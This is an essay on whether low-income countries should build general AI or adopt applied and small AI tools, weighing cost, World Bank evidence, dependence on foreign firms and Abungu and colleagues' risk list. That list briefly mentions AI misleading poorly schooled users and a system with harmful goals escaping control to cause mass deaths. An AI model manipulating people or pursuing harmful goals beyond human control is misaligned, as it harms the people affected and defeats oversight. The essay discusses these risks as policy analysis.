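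Low-income countries could not have run frontier AI projects, so the absence of such projects there is not evidence that they chose against them. These countries have less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in co-location data centres, which rent out space for computers, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), and fewer than 5% of their people have basic digital skills. The largest American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which is more than the combined economic output of the 25 low-income countries in 2025.

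Lack of money explains the absence of small projects less well, because they don't need a giant data centre, as iCog Labs in Ethiopia shows. A small project mainly needs a few people with advanced training and the time to work on something that may never make money. Countries with few such people also need them to run hospital computer systems, teach at universities and build mobile-payment services.

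### What governments have written and bought

Strategies and budgets are better evidence of priorities than a count of projects, but low-income countries have published few strategies. More than 80 countries had a national AI strategy by mid-2026, and the World Bank counts only one low-income country among them, Rwanda. Its count may leave out Ethiopia, which approved an AI policy in 2024, because the World Bank had suspended the country's income classification. Most other low-income countries, including Sudan, which has been in a civil war since 2023, have no government document that ranks AGI against other priorities.

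Rwanda's 2023 AI policy focuses on skills, computing infrastructure, data, and the use of AI in public services and business. In 2024 the African Union adopted a continental strategy that also emphasizes development, including agriculture, health and education. The strategy covers 21 of the 25 low-income countries, but most of the African Union's 55 members, including Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, are better off.

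Rwanda also hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa in April 2025, which Kapur (2025), in *AGI vs. AAI*, describes. More than 2,000 delegates came to Kigali from over 90 countries, and the talk was of "use cases" and "AI solutions". The summit had three main results:

- a commitment to set up a $60 billion fund to spread AI in Africa
- a declaration on AI with 54 signatories
- a Rwandan "scaling hub" to find practical uses of AI and help deploy them, especially in health, agriculture and education

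The hub is the clearest evidence of a low-income government's priorities, because Rwanda chose its purpose. The fund is less clear evidence, because a commitment to set one up doesn't guarantee the money. Even the full $60 billion would pay for about one and a half American-style gigawatt data centres. Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, told the summit that African countries need to be clear about what they want to do with AI before turning to matters such as digital sovereignty, though Nigeria itself is a lower-middle-income country.

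Governments also reveal their priorities by what they buy. The World Bank used an AI model to sort more than six million public contracts and found 338 for back-office AI from 19 low-income countries. It reports the uses only for low- and lower-middle-income countries combined. The most common are decision support, analysis of maps and satellite images, and early warning of disasters. Nearly all the systems make predictions rather than generate text. Low-income countries account for about a fifth of the combined group's contracts, so these patterns mostly reflect lower-middle-income countries.

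These purchases fit a plan to use AI from elsewhere, although the contract figures don't show where the systems came from. Any such plan has made little progress. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. Officials from 12 low-income and 12 lower-middle-income countries told the World Bank that the main obstacles to using AI were skills, internet access and data. This again suggests a lack of means, here for using AI, which is much cheaper than building AGI.

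The best evidence that low-income countries have chosen not to pursue general AI would be a research council in one of them that seriously considered such a project and then funded something else. Published examples are hard to find, so the claim that these countries made such a choice is mostly a guess.

### Applied AI and small AI

Kapur contrasts AGI with what he calls applied AI, tools that solve a particular problem on equipment people already have. Someone building applied AI asks whether a model can run on a refurbished phone or over a patchy connection, and whether it will raise a farmer's yield. Kapur thinks much of the developing world is converging on this approach while Silicon Valley pursues AGI. Although he admires the choice, he attributes it mainly to scarce capital and to frontier models that are hard to adapt to local languages.

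The World Bank's version is "small AI", which can mean a model with few adjustable numbers that fits on a phone, or a tool with a single job, such as recognising a crop disease. A small-AI tool can also use a large model in a distant data centre, as long as people can reach it by text or an ordinary phone call. The World Bank's *Small AI, big bets* describes a Nigerian company's device that sits in a hospital ward and turns doctors' speech into clinical notes without an internet connection.

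Most of the well-known examples of applied AI come from middle-income countries:

| Tool | Country | Income group | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistant on WhatsApp | Sierra Leone | Low | Helps teachers match lessons to pupils' level |
| Rori | Ghana | Lower-middle | Tutors pupils in mathematics by text message |
| Nuru | Kenya | Lower-middle | Diagnoses crop diseases offline |
| Cough Against TB | India | Lower-middle | Screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough |
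| InkubaLM | South Africa | Upper-middle | Processes text in five African languages |

Enthusiasm for a tool in Ghana is not evidence of Liberia's priorities, even though the tool may work just as well in Liberia. In Sierra Leone, the one low-income country in the table, teachers increasingly used the assistant instead of searching the web because its advice was cheaper and more useful.

Developers often make small applied tools by adapting large general models, so applied AI isn't really the opposite of general AI. For example, a chatbot that discusses fractions by text is useful because somebody else trained a model on a vast range of writing. A country can also do both. Kapur cites China as an example of enthusiasm for practical uses, but China also supports a national laboratory for general AI.

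Research on African languages is another case where the two overlap. Masakhane, a grassroots group of researchers, works on software for languages that the large companies have neglected, and the South African company Lelapa AI trained the language model InkubaLM from scratch. The languages cross borders, so work on Hausa in Nigeria can help people in Niger, and work on Swahili can help people in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. A machine that could do any human intellectual task would have to be good at these languages too, so anyone who collects recordings of Hausa is helping to fill a gap in today's general systems, even if their project would never appear in a survey of AGI.

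The most explicit decision to leave out AGI comes from a funder. Smith and Seward, two employees of Canada's International Development Research Centre, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2022) that advances towards general intelligence fell outside "the scope of relevance for AI in development" at the time. They were writing for AI4D Africa, a programme their employer helped fund. Funders have a lot of influence over what researchers in poor countries can work on. This statement is good evidence of how one Canadian funder saw the field, but it doesn't show what those researchers or their governments would choose.

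It is also out of date. Smith and Seward published in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT was released. They described AI models as narrow because each could do only the task it had learned, and pointed out that GPT-3 could play neither chess nor Go. Many of the tools that aid agencies now promote run on models without that limitation, so advances in general systems do matter for development. Smith and Seward also thought it could be hard to justify spending on AI at all where poverty, ill health and poor schools remained, and that reason has lasted better.

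### The case for spending on other things

The argument from opportunity cost is that money spent on a training run can't go to sanitation, poverty or schooling. In low-income countries, 27% of people have safely managed sanitation and average income is about $840 a year. In sub-Saharan Africa as a whole, 89% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text.

In a trial in Ghana, pupils who used Rori for an hour a week over eight months gained nearly an extra year of learning in mathematics, at about $5 each. The money for a $500 million frontier training run would cover 100 million pupils at that price. Fewer could be reached in practice, because many children lack phones or can't read the messages, and the gains from one trial often shrink when a programme expands. But even if the gains were much smaller, Rori would still be a better use of the money for Malawi than a model that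 would be behind the leading ones when it was finished.

AGI could be extremely valuable to poor countries, which have the greatest shortages of doctors, engineers and teachers, but that doesn't make it sensible for them to build it. Rwanda's target for research spending is about $140 million a year. If all of that went to AGI, it would equal about 0.02% of what the American companies expect to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. It would hardly bring AGI any closer, and Rwanda would get much the same benefit from AGI invented in California, if it could afford to use it.

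The World Bank recommends adopting existing tools first, then adapting them to local conditions, and building frontier systems only later. Its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) quotes the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, as saying that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. History gives this some support, since the countries that gained most from steam power or electricity weren't always the ones that invented it.

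AI tools need to be adapted to local conditions. One medical tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because its training data came from rich countries. Another, which screens for eye damage from diabetes, rejected more than a fifth of the pictures nurses took because the clinics' lighting differed from the lighting in its training data. Local researchers can fix problems like these for much less than the cost of a frontier model, and developers in San Francisco are unlikely to fix them first.

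But the case for applied AI is often weaker than its promoters suggest. The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure whether it improves patients' health or the quality or efficiency of their care. A Kenyan business assistant helped only the small firms that were already doing well. Cough Against TB correctly flagged nine in ten people, but that figure means little unless we know how many healthy people it also flagged. Kapur also reports criticisms that many of these tools may have too few users and that governments sometimes promote them for prestige. A useless crop app still wastes money, though less than a useless data centre.

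### The risks of relying on others

A country that uses other people's AI depends on the companies that make it. Those companies can raise prices, withdraw a service or drop support for a language, and a foreign government can restrict access. The World Bank acknowledges this risk but points out that companies have released many models that anyone can download and modify. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the company stops offering it.

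That safeguard may be shrinking. According to the World Bank's own figures, the share of notable new models that developers release openly has fallen steadily since 2020. If the best models become closed, countries that planned to adapt them will have to use older ones or pay for access. Low-income countries that follow the World Bank's sequence could then stay permanently at the first step, still building skills and infrastructure while the best technology moves out of reach.

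Building a national AGI wouldn't end a low-income country's dependence on other countries. A laboratory in Kigali would still need foreign chips, and probably foreign cloud computing and investors. Low-income countries could reduce their dependence more cheaply by keeping copies of open models, buying from several suppliers and training people to move services from one model to another.

The critics of AGI as a "north-star goal" also objected that it lets a few companies decide what AI is for. People in low-income countries have less say in those companies than almost anyone. Applied research gives them control over the tools they use locally, but no influence over what the underlying model can do, which values it learned or how fast its makers develop it.

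### Why Abungu and colleagues want countries to prepare

The strongest case for paying attention to AGI in poor countries comes from people who don't ask them to build it. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, mean by "highly capable AI" systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six risks:

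- **Economic decline.** Rich countries may automate work that they now send abroad, and poorer countries would lose the advantage of cheap labour.
- **Worse wars.** More armed groups could get autonomous weapons, including from foreign backers.
- **Lasting dictatorships.** Governments could watch and intimidate opponents with far fewer officials, who might otherwise disobey.
- **Manipulation.** People in some developing countries trust AI more, and on average have had less schooling that might help them to notice when it misleads them.
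- **Loss of culture.** Models that learn mostly from Western material may spread Western norms.
- **Loss of control.** A system with harmful goals could cause mass deaths anywhere, including in countries that had no part in building it.

They argue for acting early because domestic rules may come too late. People can get round a national ban with software that disguises their location, and the data centres may be in another country. Governments would therefore do better to influence the technology while companies are still developing it.

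Abungu and colleagues write about more than 130 countries, which face very different risks. Losing outsourced office work is an immediate danger for India and the Philippines, but hardly for Chad. According to the World Bank, generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. The larger economic risk for low-income countries is that, if robots become cheap enough in the future, those that haven't yet industrialised may lose the chance to grow as Viet Nam did, by exporting factory goods.

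The risk of worse wars applies more directly to low-income countries. Abungu and colleagues cite accusations that foreign governments have supplied drones to the warring sides in Sudan. Such weapons don't require anything close to AGI, so the risk to Sudan doesn't depend on whether the companies ever build it.

Abungu and colleagues think that training a model further on local material does little to change the cultural values it learned first. The World Bank, by contrast, expects adaptation to bring developing countries the largest benefits, and points to regional models that sometimes handle local languages better than global ones. Both could be right, because extra training can teach a model to recognise a diseased cassava leaf or write better Hausa without changing the Californian values behind its advice about a family quarrel.

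Their case is weakest on influence. They recommend expert study groups, national policies specifically on highly capable AI, and coalitions to pressure the companies and Western governments, but they don't show that such pressure has worked. Brazil offers some encouragement. In July 2024 its data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI, and let the company resume only after it agreed to tell users and give them a way to object. But Brazil has more than 200 million people, most of them online, and Meta wants their business. Burundi alone would have much less to bargain with, which is a reason to form coalitions but also to expect less from them.

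### Building, studying, governing and using

Much of the disagreement about priorities goes away once you separate the different things a country could do about AGI:

| Activity | Approximate cost | Examples in low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Building a frontier system | Billions of dollars | None known |
| Small-scale research on general AI | Hundreds of thousands of dollars a year | iCog Labs in Ethiopia |
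| Studying and governing AI from elsewhere | Salaries for a few experts | Rwanda's AI policy |
| Using and adapting AI | From a few dollars per user | The teaching assistant in Sierra Leone |

The opportunity-cost argument is overwhelming against building a frontier system but much weaker against small-scale research. A team that costs $500,000 a year costs as much as Rori tutoring for 100,000 pupils, but universities everywhere spend money on research with no immediate use, partly because it trains people. A good mathematician in Kampala who wants to study how machines learn may be worth supporting, especially if they would otherwise leave.

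Studying and governing AI is cheap enough that low-income countries can do it alongside applied work, and both need many of the same people. Someone who can test whether a diagnostic tool works in Luganda can also help a minister judge what a more general system could do and which of the supplier's promises to believe.
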